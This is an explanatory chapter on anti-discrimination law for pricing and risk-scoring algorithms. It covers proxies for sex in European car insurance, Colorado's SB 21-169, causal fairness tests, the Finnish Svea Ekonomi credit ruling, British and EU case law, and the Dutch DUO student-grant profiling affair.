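A man and a woman with the same x pay the same, but men and women may still differ in x. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers may use a factor correlated with sex if it is a true risk factor in its own right, as Mondaq's *Guidelines on the practical impact of the Test-Achats judgment* explains. Engine size qualifies, even though more men drive powerful cars. A factor that predicts claims only by indicating sex does not qualify, so *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* goes too far in concluding that insurers may use proxies as substitutes for sex.

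For example, suppose men cost an insurer £600 a year in claims and women £400, whatever their job. There are equal numbers of each. Of the men, 90% are civil engineers and 10% are dental nurses, and for women the shares are reversed. After the ban, the insurer refits its formula using job title:

| | Price using sex | Price using job title |
|---|---|---|
| Male engineer | £600 | £580 |
| Female engineer | £400 | £580 |
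| Male dental nurse | £600 | £420 |
| Female dental nurse | £400 | £420 |
| Average for men | £600 | £564 |
| Average for women | £400 | £436 |

Although the formula doesn't use sex, £128 of the £200 gap remains, and female engineers pay £180 more than before. Job title fails the guidelines' test here because engineers and nurses of the same sex cost the insurer the same amount. As with colleges and race, this can be seen only by comparing people within each sex, so the insurer must still record sex even though it may not use it to set prices.

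*Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) reports that, in real data, leaving sex out of a pricing model barely reduced the association between sex and premiums. One reason was that the model used whether the policy had a second driver, which differs between men and women.

### Job titles and driving data

In 2015 the economist Stephen McDonald reported that British insurers charged civil engineers 13% more than average and dental nurses 10% less, according to *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016). McDonald saw job titles as a loophole in the ban on pricing by sex. The credit rating agency Fitch disagreed, arguing in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* that a person's job is related to their driving habits. It pointed to a 2011 survey as a sign that insurers had not been using jobs as a proxy for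 sex.

Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Engineers might pay more because they drive more, so McDonald's percentages do not prove that insurers used job titles as a proxy for sex. Fitch's survey dates from before the ban, when insurers could use sex openly and had no reason to look for a substitute.

Driving data is easier to defend. Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* describes a British insurer called "drive like a girl" that launched after the ruling. It accepted both sexes but required customers to install a device that monitored their driving. If women drive more gently on average, they will still pay less on average, but a gentle male driver gets the same discount. This is closer to what critics of sex-based pricing asked for. But such devices can also record when and where people drive, which may reveal a customer's working hours and neighbourhood.

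### Who paid more after the European ban

A month after the ban, the price comparison site Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013) reported that British women's premiums had risen by 8% on average and men's had fallen by 6%. Women aged 17 and 18 paid 50% more. In Germany, according to Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization*, a newspaper summed up the new prices as "more expensive for all". Newcastle University (2016) points out that the ruling did not require insurers to raise anyone's price, since they could have lowered men's prices instead.

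The British gap fell from £121 in December 2011 to £27 in March 2013, but was back at £121 in June 2017, according to figures from the comparison site Confused.com quoted by PassMeFast, a driving school company. The table adds averages from *Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules*, which uses data from another comparison site, and from Confused.com's *Car insurance for women*. Britain has kept the ban since leaving the EU.

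| Period | Men | Women | Men pay more by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | £592 | £494 | 20% |
| June to August 2017 | £821 | £649 | 27% |
| March to May 2026 | £764 | £628 | 22% |
| March to May 2026, aged 17 to 20 | £2,140 | £1,440 | 49% |

The sources disagree about the initial gap. Uswitch put it at 2% in the same month that the other site put it at 20%, probably because different people use the two sites. The direction of change after 2013 is clearer, but these averages can't separate the possible causes. Insurers may have given more weight to factors that indicate sex. Men also have more driving convictions, make more expensive claims and drive more powerful cars, according to *Car insurance for women*. Insurers can lawfully charge for all of these.

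Average quotes by title can be misleading about the effect of sex. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* reports that in early 2025 quotes averaged £1,695 for a "Mr", £1,331 for a "Miss", £863 for a "Mrs" and £720 for a "Ms". The difference between "Miss" and "Mrs" cannot come from sex, and age is a more likely explanation.

### Colorado compares the gap with the risk

Colorado's legislature chose not to list permitted factors. Its law, SB 21-169 (2021), covers insurers' use of outside data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, and of models that use such data. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), an insurer discriminates unfairly if the data or model it uses is correlated with a protected attribute, that use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group, and the outcome exceeds "the reasonable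 correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes the insurer's losses and costs.

Suppose a car insurer charges more for driving at night, and more people in group B work night shifts. The charge raises group B's average premium by $90 relative to group A's, while night driving accounts for $60 more in claims. On the simplest reading of the law:

Excess = gap in premiums − gap in claims = $90 − $60 = $30

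The insurer would have to remove the $30 but could keep the other $60. A list can only permit or forbid night driving as a rating factor. Colorado's approach resembles Plečko and Bareinboim's condition for permitted pathways, except that they would also object to a premium gap smaller than the gap in claims.

The statute does not specify how to calculate a "reasonable correlation". It requires insurers to disclose the outside data they use, maintain a system for detecting unfair discrimination, and report the results. An officer must attest that the system is working. Insurers do not have to ask customers for their race, so many would have to estimate it to test for discrimination, as lenders do.

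The insurance commissioner decides which kinds of insurance these duties cover. The first regulation, in 2023, applied to life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) added car and health insurers from October 15, 2025, and required their first full compliance reports by July 1, 2026. It lists driving data as an outside source for car insurance. The statute protects people on grounds including sex, religion and disability, but the regulation requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race. It refers to quantitative tests that the Division is to set, but gives no formula or maximum gap.

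The statute also exempts traditional practices from testing unless they are part of a model that uses outside data. A long-established factor could therefore produce a large gap without being tested.

The three jurisdictions would judge the job-title formula differently. The arithmetic would be the same if engineers and nurses differed by race instead of sex.

| Rule | What decides the case | Likely result for job title |
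|---|---|---|
| California's list | Whether the commissioner has approved job title | Forbidden unless approved |
| European guidelines | Whether job title affects claims in its own right | Forbidden, because it only indicates the group |
| Colorado's test | Whether the premium gap exceeds the claims gap | Probably permitted, because £128 is less than £200 |

The last result shows a weakness in Colorado's definition. The definition relies on correlation, so a pure proxy can pass if the group it indicates has higher claims. The commissioner could prevent this by ruling that such a correlation is not "reasonable", but the statute does not require the commissioner to do so.

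None of these rules depends on why a group has higher claims. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, an article on American constitutional law, argues that courts should ask why sex predicts a trait and presume against using sex as a predictor if past injustice is the likely reason. The same question matters for location. A district might have more accidents because the city never repaired its roads.

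### Testing one premium against a list

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, turn the idea of a list into a formal test. A regulator names the sensitive variables, which are the protected attributes and anything that causes them, such as the religion of a person's parents. The company then asks the regulator to allow certain variables, and has to justify each one much as an employer justifies a practice by business necessity. A system is fair if this holds for every possible customer:

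Decision with the sensitive variables changed and the allowed variables fixed = actual decision

Suppose sex is the sensitive variable and an insurer uses this formula:

Premium = £300 + 2p × annual miles + £80 for a powerful engine

A man drives 12,000 miles a year in a powerful car, so he pays £300 + £240 + £80 = £620. According to the regulator's causal diagram, he would have driven 9,000 miles in a less powerful car if he had been a woman. The regulator changes his sex in the diagram and recalculates the premium, keeping any allowed variable at its actual value.

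| Allowed variables | Miles | Powerful engine | Premium as a woman | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | No | £480 | Unfair |
| Mileage | 12,000 | No | £540 | Unfair |
| Mileage and engine | 12,000 | Yes | £620 | Fair for this customer |

The European rule against direct discrimination corresponds to allowing every rating factor, so this formula passes. If the regulator allows only mileage, the insurer must remove the engine charge. The test applies to each customer separately, so an advantage for some women cannot cancel a disadvantage for others, as it could in the average direct effect at Berkeley.

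Adding a variable to the list can also make a fair system unfair. Suppose a £60 charge for driving mainly in the city replaces the engine charge, and the man drives mainly on motorways but would have driven mainly in the city as a woman. He pays £300 + £240 = £540. As a woman he would pay £300 + £180 + £60, also £540, so the formula passes when no variables are allowed. If the regulator allows mileage, his mileage stays at 12,000 in the comparison and the premium as a woman rises to £600. The formula then fails because lower mileage no longer offsets the city charge. A regulator who adds a factor to the list may therefore have to recheck formulas that had already passed.

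### Proxies and disguised inputs

An insurer's program may simply read a customer's job from a form. Changing the sex on that form would not change the job, so a formula based on job title would pass the test above. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a check on the inputs that are not allowed. For the engineers in the earlier example, it compares the share of men among them with the share among all customers, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread:

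|0.5 − 0.9| ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The regulator sets the highest acceptable value. If that limit were 0.1, the insurer would have to drop job title or persuade the regulator to allow it. The regulator also has to check whether combinations of inputs reveal anything about sex beyond what the allowed variables already reveal.

An allowed variable can encode a forbidden one. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that changes the last digit of each salary to record the applicant's sex. An insurer could do the same with mileage, entering 12,001 for a man and 12,000 for a woman, and then set prices by the last digit. To catch this, the regulator has to know how the insurer calculates its inputs.

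No known method can quickly check every possible customer of a complicated system, since 1,000 yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Chockler and Halpern suggest checking only real applicants, which takes little time if there are few sensitive variables and each has few values. But age has many values, and insurers use it heavily. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces comparisons between pairs of values with rates of change. If driving experience is the only permitted pathway, one more year of age must not change the premium directly, and the change through experience must match the change in expected claims.

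Chockler and Halpern's definition has no such limit, so an insurer permitted to use mileage could charge 20p a mile instead of 2p and still pass.

### What a list does well, and where it fails

Before an insurer in California builds a pricing formula, both it and its customers know which factors it may use. The regulator can check compliance without resolving any dispute about causes. When the state removed sex from the permitted factors, it had insurers submit marked-up copies of their rate manuals so that staff could confirm they had removed sex and nothing else. Consumers can also read the manuals. In Colorado, by contrast, the documents that insurers submit under SB 21-169 are confidential, and a customer who sues cannot use them as evidence.

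California's list also has a democratic basis, but a weaker one than the 1988 vote suggests, because voters chose only three of the factors. Commissioners chose the rest, including sex, which one commissioner removed less than three months after publishing the proposal. Colorado's legislators voted on a general standard and left the commissioner to decide how to test for it, which gives that official at least as much power as California's commissioner has.

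New data sources are a problem mainly for laws that list forbidden factors. After Europe banned insurers from using sex to set prices, they could still use any other factor until someone challenged it. In California, insurers cannot use a new factor until the commissioner approves it. This requirement protects drivers from unexamined proxies, but it can also exclude data that would measure risk more fairly than location does.

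A list also covers factors individually, while insurers combine them. Most of the Californian insurers in the department's forecast varied the effect of sex by driving experience, so the forecast changes for new and experienced drivers went in opposite directions. A combination of permitted factors can also act as a proxy for a factor that isn't on the list.

Whoever controls the list will face lobbying. *Insurance industry dismayed by ECJ ruling*, in Insurance Age, reports that the Association of British Insurers said it had fought a ban on sex-based pricing for a decade. In Colorado, the lobbying was over which attributes to protect. The state senate removed disability from the bill, and a disability group protested to a house committee, according to testimony in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB21-169 Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The final law includes disability,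 but a group without an organised lobby might not have noticed the removal in time.

A state could combine the two approaches. The commissioner would decide in public which factors insurers may use, and each insurer would then have to show that no approved factor produced a larger gap in premiums than in claims. Insurers could not use job title unless the commissioner approved it, and an insurer could not charge 20p a mile for mileage that costs it 2p.

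## The Finnish credit-scoring ruling: indirect discrimination in European and British law

An insurer in California can look up which facts it may use before it sets a price. In Finland, by contrast, a tribunal told a lender which facts it should not have used, nearly three years after the lender had turned a customer down.

The customer was a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area. In July 2015 he tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to explain its decision, then that it had relied on a statistical credit score.

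He had no payment defaults on record, and the company did not ask about his income. His score depended on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The scoring system calculated what share of each group had a poor credit history, and gave fewer points to groups with a higher share. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Finland's Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

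The invented figures below show how this could happen. An applicant needs 60 points, and the man has 53.

| Input | His points | Points for another group | His total after this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 12 (man) | 20 (woman) | 61 |
| First language | 13 (Finnish) | 20 (Swedish) | 60 |
| Place of residence | 12 (rural) | 18 (urban) | 59 |
| Age | 16 (thirties) | 20 (fifties) | 57 |

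The applicant would get the loan if only his sex or only his language were changed. Changing his address or age alone would not get him the loan, but changing both would. An auditor who changed one input at a time and looked only at the decision would therefore miss the effects of address and age. The tribunal objected to the use of all four inputs and called it multiple discrimination.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official who helps people with discrimination complaints, had brought the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal after failing to reach a settlement. The tribunal prohibited the company from continuing the practice, in a decision that EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates to March 21, 2018. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) reports that the tribunal also set a fine of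 €100,000, payable only if the company did not change its policy within six months.

Svea Ekonomi's country manager told the news outlet MTV Uutiset that many lenders used similar scoring and that no outside body could set the company's lending criteria. He said the company would appeal, but it never did.

### Which inputs the tribunal accepted

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) quotes the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal accepted that lenders want to make a profit and have a legitimate reason to check whether customers can repay. But it held that a lender must assess the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, and may not base its decision solely on a model of how other people behave.

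The tribunal rejected the four inputs for different reasons. The company had no evidence that where a person lived showed anything about that person's ability to repay. Scoring by first language would in practice separate people along ethnic lines. European law already banned the use of sex as a risk factor in financial services. The tribunal found the use of age unacceptable in this case, but thought age might be relevant for young people with little credit history.

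The tribunal overstated the contrast between individual and statistical assessment. A lender that looks at income also relies on how other people with that income have repaid. But income directly affects whether someone can afford the payments, while first language does not. The ruling is easier to defend as a decision about which inputs are acceptable than as an objection to statistical assessment.

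In causal terms, the tribunal closed the direct pathways from sex and language to the decision and left open the ones through income, debt and employment. If Swedish speakers earn more on average, a lender that follows the ruling may still approve more of them. Someone could challenge the use of income as indirect discrimination, but the lender would have a much stronger defence.

Group data was attractive to online shops because they have little time to investigate a customer's finances. Finnish lenders can now consult a national register of incomes and loans. FIN-FSA, the country's financial regulator, reports in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) that every lender it examined used the register. Yet eight years after the ruling, some lenders still had not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

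### Direct discrimination and exact proxies

The tribunal found direct discrimination, which in European and British law means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. It resembles disparate treatment, but a claimant does not have to prove a bad motive. Svea Ekonomi wanted to avoid losses, and the finding did not require that it disliked men. Under this rule, the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday would not have failed merely because the company did not mean to discriminate, but the plaintiffs would still have had to show that they were rejected because of their race or age.

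A good reason rarely helps the defendant either. Sargeant and Magnusson quote the British judge Lady Hale, who wrote in a 2009 case that for direct discrimination "the law admits of no defence", however benign the motives. There are exceptions. For example, the EU's race directive allows genuine job requirements and measures that compensate for disadvantage, and British financial firms may use age to price risk. The EU's highest court removed a similar exception for sex in insurance in *Test-Achats*.

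Finland's *Non-discrimination Act* (Ministry of Justice, Finland, 2014) is more lenient. It lets a company justify different treatment that has an acceptable aim and uses proportionate means, unless the treatment is based on ethnic origin. Svea Ekonomi tried this defence and failed because its means were not proportionate.

A company cannot escape the rule by replacing the attribute with an exact proxy, a criterion that corresponds to it exactly. The leading British case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), concerned a swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay while a woman of 61 did not. The council never mentioned sex, but state pension age depended on it, so this was direct discrimination. Courts have also treated pregnancy as an exact proxy for being female, although most women are not pregnant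 at any given time.

Most proxies in automated systems are inexact. College H in the lending example could be a close proxy for race under American law, but a fifth of its students were white, so in Britain it would not be an exact proxy and an applicant would normally have to claim indirect discrimination. It is also unclear how the word "exact" applies to a model that combines many inputs and might infer sex correctly for 99 people in 100. Sargeant and Magnusson found no British guidance on the use of protected attributes in automated decisions.

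They point out that British law does not generally forbid companies from knowing or considering a protected attribute. The Finnish ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, likewise told MTV Uutiset that asking applicants their sex was not a problem in itself. European lenders may therefore have more freedom than American ones to use such data to test a model, though not to lower anyone's score.

### A neighbourhood as a proxy for ethnicity

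In 2017 the ombudsman had warned that scoring people by where they live could also allow indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, MTV Uutiset reported. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already considered a rule applied to a neighbourhood in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015).

CHEZ, an electricity company, normally installed its meters 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, it put every meter six to seven metres up on a pylon, and said this was to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop there, could not check her meter and suspected that the company was overcharging her. According to EU Law Analysis (2015), CHEZ's lawyer said at the hearing that the company's engineers looked at a district's situation and did not know individual customers'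 payment records.

Nikolova told the court that she was not Roma. The judges held that she could still claim discrimination, because she suffered the same disadvantage on account of her neighbours' ethnicity. They also held that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though other people lived there too. Treating a district differently can therefore be direct discrimination even if the district is not an exact proxy for ethnicity, provided that the company chose it because of ethnicity.

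This is awkward for causal definitions that change one person's attribute. If Nikolova had been Roma, her meter would have been just as high, so under counterfactual fairness there was no discrimination against her. The relevant question is whether CHEZ would still have used pylons if the ethnic make-up of the whole district had been different. To answer it, an analyst would need a diagram of how the company chose districts, with an arrow from a district's make-up to that choice, and not just a diagram of how customers came to live there.

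Data on tampering in each district would help to test that arrow. If 10 mainly Roma districts and 10 others had equally high rates of tampering, but CHEZ used pylons only in the mainly Roma ones, tampering could hardly explain the choice. CHEZ produced no such data and said that tampering was common knowledge.

The court's rule on burden shifting allows for such gaps. The claimant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. The judges listed facts that could count against CHEZ:

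- It used the pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- It had said in other cases that Roma people were behind most of the tampering.
- It offered no proof of the tampering.
- It treated every resident as a suspect, whatever they had done.

The judges left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. If that court presumed discrimination, CHEZ would have to show that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity. They added that a defendant's refusal to disclose information must not defeat the purpose of the law, a principle that would help someone facing a secret scoring formula.

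### Claimants do not have to explain the gap

Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the defendant cannot justify it. In 2017, Britain's Supreme Court decided how much of the mechanism behind the disadvantage a claimant has to prove. The judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*, concerned a general skills test that Home Office staff had to pass for promotion.

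A 2010 report found that the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate. If 60% of white candidates passed, for instance, about 24% of minority candidates did. For candidates aged 35 or over, the rate was 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. Each gap had a 0.1% probability of arising by chance, but nobody knew why the gaps existed.

The Home Office argued that the 49 claimants had to prove why the test disadvantaged their group. Lower courts disagreed on this, and the Supreme Court sided with the claimants. Lady Hale wrote that the law had never required an explanation of why a rule disadvantages a group: "It is enough that it does." Claimants must show that the rule caused the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves. The Home Office could still try to show that a particular person had failed because he arrived late, or that the test was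 justified.

Lady Hale warned in *Essop* that a correlation is not the same as a causal link, so Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Essop v Home Office* goes slightly too far when it concludes that claimants can now prove the link from correlation alone. The link was easy to see in *Essop* because anyone who failed the test could not be promoted. It would be harder to see in a program that combines hundreds of inputs, where claimants might have to treat the whole program as the rule.

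Like American plaintiffs, the claimants did not need a complete causal diagram. A path-specific analysis would have to establish whether the gap came from schooling, biased marking or something else. That information was more useful to the Home Office than to the claimants, because the Home Office could drop one part of the test if that part caused most of the gap and had little to do with senior jobs.

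In the same judgment, the court decided a second case, in which the reason for a pay gap was known. Muslim prison chaplains earned £31,847 a year on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. Pay rose with length of service, and the Prison Service had given Muslim chaplains salaried jobs only since 2002. An appeal tribunal had compared only chaplains hired since then, which removed the disadvantage. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison and included every chaplain the pay scale affected.

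CHEZ had similarly argued that the court should compare Nikolova's district only with districts where tampering was equally common, her lawyer wrote in EU Law Analysis (2015). The judges held instead that all the company's customers in the town were in a comparable situation.

Both defendants in effect asked the court to hold a mediator fixed, as the Berkeley study did with department, which would have permitted the mediator before anyone had justified it. The European and British courts instead compared everyone affected, so start dates or tampering could count only as a justification, which the defendant has to prove. This order seems better, since the defendant chose the rule and the claimant should not lose because of an unproven assumption that the rule is fair.

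### Conditional estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson turn British law into a formula that separates real differences between people from a model's mistakes. They imagine a true model that gives each person's actual probability of, say, defaulting on a loan. Nobody ever sees this model, and a lender can only estimate it from data:

Estimation error = predicted probability − true probability

Legitimate features are those that would belong in the true model. A postcode is legitimate for flood insurance because it indicates the terrain, but probably not for university admissions. Hair length may indicate a borrower's sex, but it has no causal role in repayment. A model satisfies conditional estimation parity if, among people with the same legitimate features, the average error is the same for every protected group:

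E[error | protected attribute, legitimate features] = E[error | legitimate features]

E stands for the average. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and the two groups have the same incomes and debts. The table shows the same predictions in two possible situations.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| True rate, situation 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
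| Error, situation 1 | +3 points | −1 point | +1 point |
| True rate, situation 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Error, situation 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first situation, each group's error differs from the overall average by 2 points, so the model fails. In the second, it passes, although it predicts twice as many defaults for men as for women. A model that overestimated everyone's risk by 3 points would also pass, because the formula measures only differences between groups.

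The formula is easier to apply than it might seem, even though the true model is unknown. If 5 in every 100 men with a certain income and level of debt default on their loans, their average true probability of default is about 5%, even though nobody knows the probability for any individual. A lender could therefore compare predicted and actual defaults for each group. It would need repayment records for people like those it rejects, and accurate records of who defaulted.

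This approach needs a list of legitimate features but, unlike path-specific fairness, does not need a complete causal diagram. It resembles Plečko and Bareinboim's condition for permitted pathways, since both allow a gap in predictions that matches a real gap.

Sargeant and Magnusson apply their framework to only one real case, the Finnish ruling. They found no reported British judgment on a comparable automated system. They argue that Svea Ekonomi violated conditional estimation parity because its system scored Finnish and Swedish speakers differently even when their legitimate features were the same. They give no figures for the error, but reason that the tribunal had established that there was no legitimate difference between the two groups.

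This argument confuses what is true with what the law permits. Sargeant and Magnusson exclude sex from the true model because the law bans its use, but the scoring system gave men fewer points because more of them had poor credit records, and a ban does not remove that difference. Income and debts might explain it, in which case using sex would indeed be an estimation error, but the company never collected the data needed to check. The tribunal did not need to resolve this, because using sex was unlawful whether or not it predicted default.

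The framework also fits *Essop* poorly in one respect. Sargeant and Magnusson write that raw disparities carry little legal weight until someone accounts for legitimate differences, but the *Essop* claimants relied on raw pass rates to establish their disadvantage. The formula would be more useful to a defendant who has to justify a model or a lender that wants to test one before using it.

### Proportionality and business necessity

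A defendant can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This defence has the same role as business necessity in the American three-step test, but differs from it in three ways.

| | American employment law | EU and British law |
|---|---|---|
| What must be proved | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The aim is legitimate, and the means are appropriate, necessary and not excessively harmful |
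| Who must prove it | The employer proves necessity, and the plaintiff proves that a better alternative exists | The defendant proves all of it |
| How courts examine alternatives | Only if the plaintiff shows one that meets the employer's needs and the employer refuses it | As part of deciding whether the rule was necessary |

The first difference is that a European court also weighs the harm. Legal Island's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (Judgment) [2015]* explains that the Bulgarian court had to consider whether the harm to residents' interests was excessive compared with the reasons for the pylons. The company could therefore lose even if pylons were the only way to stop tampering. Under Title VII, a practice that meets the necessity test and has no suitable alternative is lawful however large the gap between groups.

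The second difference matters most when the evidence is weak. In the hiring example, an applicant proposed a short work trial in place of the diploma rule. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the trial would find equally good workers. The applicant would lose in the United States for not having proved the alternative, whereas in Britain the employer would lose because it has not proved that it needs the diploma rule.

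The European test can be less strict about alternatives in practice than in principle. In the chaplains' case, Lady Hale wrote that the burden of proof is on the employer, but that claimants should challenge any assertion that nothing else was possible. The tribunal must then consider any alternatives that are suggested or obvious. The appeal tribunal had thought of several, such as backdating the Muslim chaplains' length of service, but the Supreme Court let the original finding for the Prison Service stand. Alternatives were a question of fact for the first tribunal, which an appeal court could not reopen, so a claimant who thinks of a better rule only on appeal may be too late.

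The range of alternatives can also be wider than in the Upstart dispute, which concerned versions of one model. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that searching for a less discriminatory algorithm should not replace searching for other ways to make the decision, including ways that use no algorithm. Svea Ekonomi, for example, could have asked the man what he earned.

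## Dutch student-grant checks: review panels and written records of the choice

The Finnish tribunal judged a lender's criteria after the lender had used them. The Dutch government education agency, DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), used three criteria to choose students for fraud checks for 11 years before anyone established whom the criteria affected. Two Dutch organisations have developed ways to examine such criteria before an agency uses them.

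Dutch students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and some claimed it while living at home. To find them, DUO gave students with this grant a risk score from 0 to 180. Students in vocational education scored higher than those in higher professional education, who scored higher than university students. Younger students and those who lived near their parents also scored higher. DUO calculated the score with fixed rules, without machine learning or data on nationality or origin.

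The score only produced a ranking. According to the education minister's letter to parliament of March 1, 2024 (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*), staff then started with the highest scores in each municipality and looked for reasons to visit a student's address. They did not visit students who lived in student residences. They treated registration at a relative's address as a reason to visit, even though students who lodged with relatives were entitled to the larger grant.

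### What the investigations found

In June 2023 Dutch news media reported that DUO was checking students with a migration background strikingly often. The minister replaced the risk scores with random checks and asked the consulting firm PwC to investigate. PwC could not get data on students' own backgrounds in time, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. Students in neighbourhoods where that share was high were more likely to get a home visit, partly because of their scores and partly because of the choices staff made afterwards.

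The national statistics office then linked DUO's records to data on students' origins. A second *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), dated May 22, reports that students with a non-European migration background were over-represented at several steps, and that the distortion seemed stronger than PwC had found. Of the students who lodged objections, 86% had such a background, but that figure is a poor measure of the selection because it also depends on who decided to object.

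Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, studied the scores of 214,599 students from 2014. They worked with Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that had also helped DUO with its own inquiry. Their program sorted students into clusters with very different rates of high scores (60 or more), without using information about origin. They then used the statistics office's totals to estimate the share of students with a non-European migration background in each cluster.

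| Typical students in the cluster | Number | High score | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational education, living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clusters were almost certain to differ in their scores, because the program formed them from the three characteristics that determine the score. The last column is more informative. If students of different origins in the same cluster had the same chance of a high score, about 28% of those with a non-European background would have had one, compared with 18% of the others.

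In a causal diagram of DUO's rules, origin affects the score only through mediators. The minister gave distance from the parents' home as the example, because the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average. That statistic covers the children of people over 55, not students specifically, but Holstege and colleagues found a similar pattern among students.

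Age probably had the opposite effect overall. Students aged 23 and over were more likely to have a non-European background, and DUO considered older students less risky. If DUO had dropped age and kept the other two criteria, the gap might have grown.

DUO could have defended the criteria if they had predicted misuse well, but it had introduced them without evidence. When analysts compared the scores with random samples from 2014 and 2017, age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance predicted it somewhat, but only at certain distances and among students in higher education. Inspectors found misuse in roughly a third of about 26,800 home visits between 2012 and 2023. That rate does not show that the criteria worked, because staff had also used other signs to pick the addresses, such as too many residents for the floor area.

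The minister concluded that this was indirect discrimination and apologised on behalf of the government. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* argues that the system also discriminated by socio-economic status, which is consistent with the higher scores for vocational students.

Parliament had known the criteria for years. Members had pressed for stricter checks, and the ministry had sent them the list around the time the system began. They could see which inputs were permitted, as Californian drivers can, but the list had no figures on whether the inputs worked or whom they affected.

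### Why DUO had to repay everyone

In October 2024 a Dutch court annulled one of DUO's decisions because indirect discrimination in the selection had made the evidence unlawful. The government then decided to reverse all financial measures that DUO had taken after risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, as DUO's *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026) confirms. According to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, the government set aside €61 million for just over 10,000 students, or roughly €6,000 each.

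This includes students who really were living with their parents. In the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, Boomsma (2026) objected to part of a further plan to pay €2,000 in damages to students whom DUO had fined, but accepted that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters should receive compensation. According to another motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, 25,000 students were eligible for compensation.

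The agency therefore lost even its correct findings. A random sample in 2012 would have cost far less than €61 million and could have shown that two of the three criteria were weak.

### The human rights institute's test

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) has published a framework for testing risk profiles, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), which covers discrimination by race and nationality and replaced a 2021 version. Its shorter guide for practitioners, also titled *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), divides the test into two stages.

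The agency begins with its complete list of criteria. It must remove race, skin colour and ethnic background, and cannot justify keeping them. It may use nationality only if citizenship is relevant to the rule it enforces. The agency then looks for proxies. The guide names several that research and case law have identified, including language skills, postcode, income, family composition and a donation to a mosque.

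If the profile contains a likely proxy, the agency has to answer four questions:

1. Is the aim legitimate, and does the agency have the power to enforce this rule?
2. Does the profile work? The agency measures what random checks find, then tries out the profile without penalising anyone. The profile must find substantially more.
3. Is it necessary, or would a comparably effective and affordable method do less harm? A small gain or a limited saving is not enough.
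4. Is the gain worth the harm to the people checked and the stigma for their group?

Suppose random visits find misuse at 10 of every 100 addresses. A profile that uses distance finds it at 16 of every 100, and adding type of education doesn't change that figure. Distance therefore passes the second question, but type of education fails because it adds nothing, even if people consider it a sign of fraud. The guide does not define "substantially", so an agency whose profile found misuse at 12 of every 100 addresses would have the kind of dispute Upstart had with its monitor.

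The institute puts the burden of proof on the agency throughout, because people seldom know that a profile selected them, let alone how.

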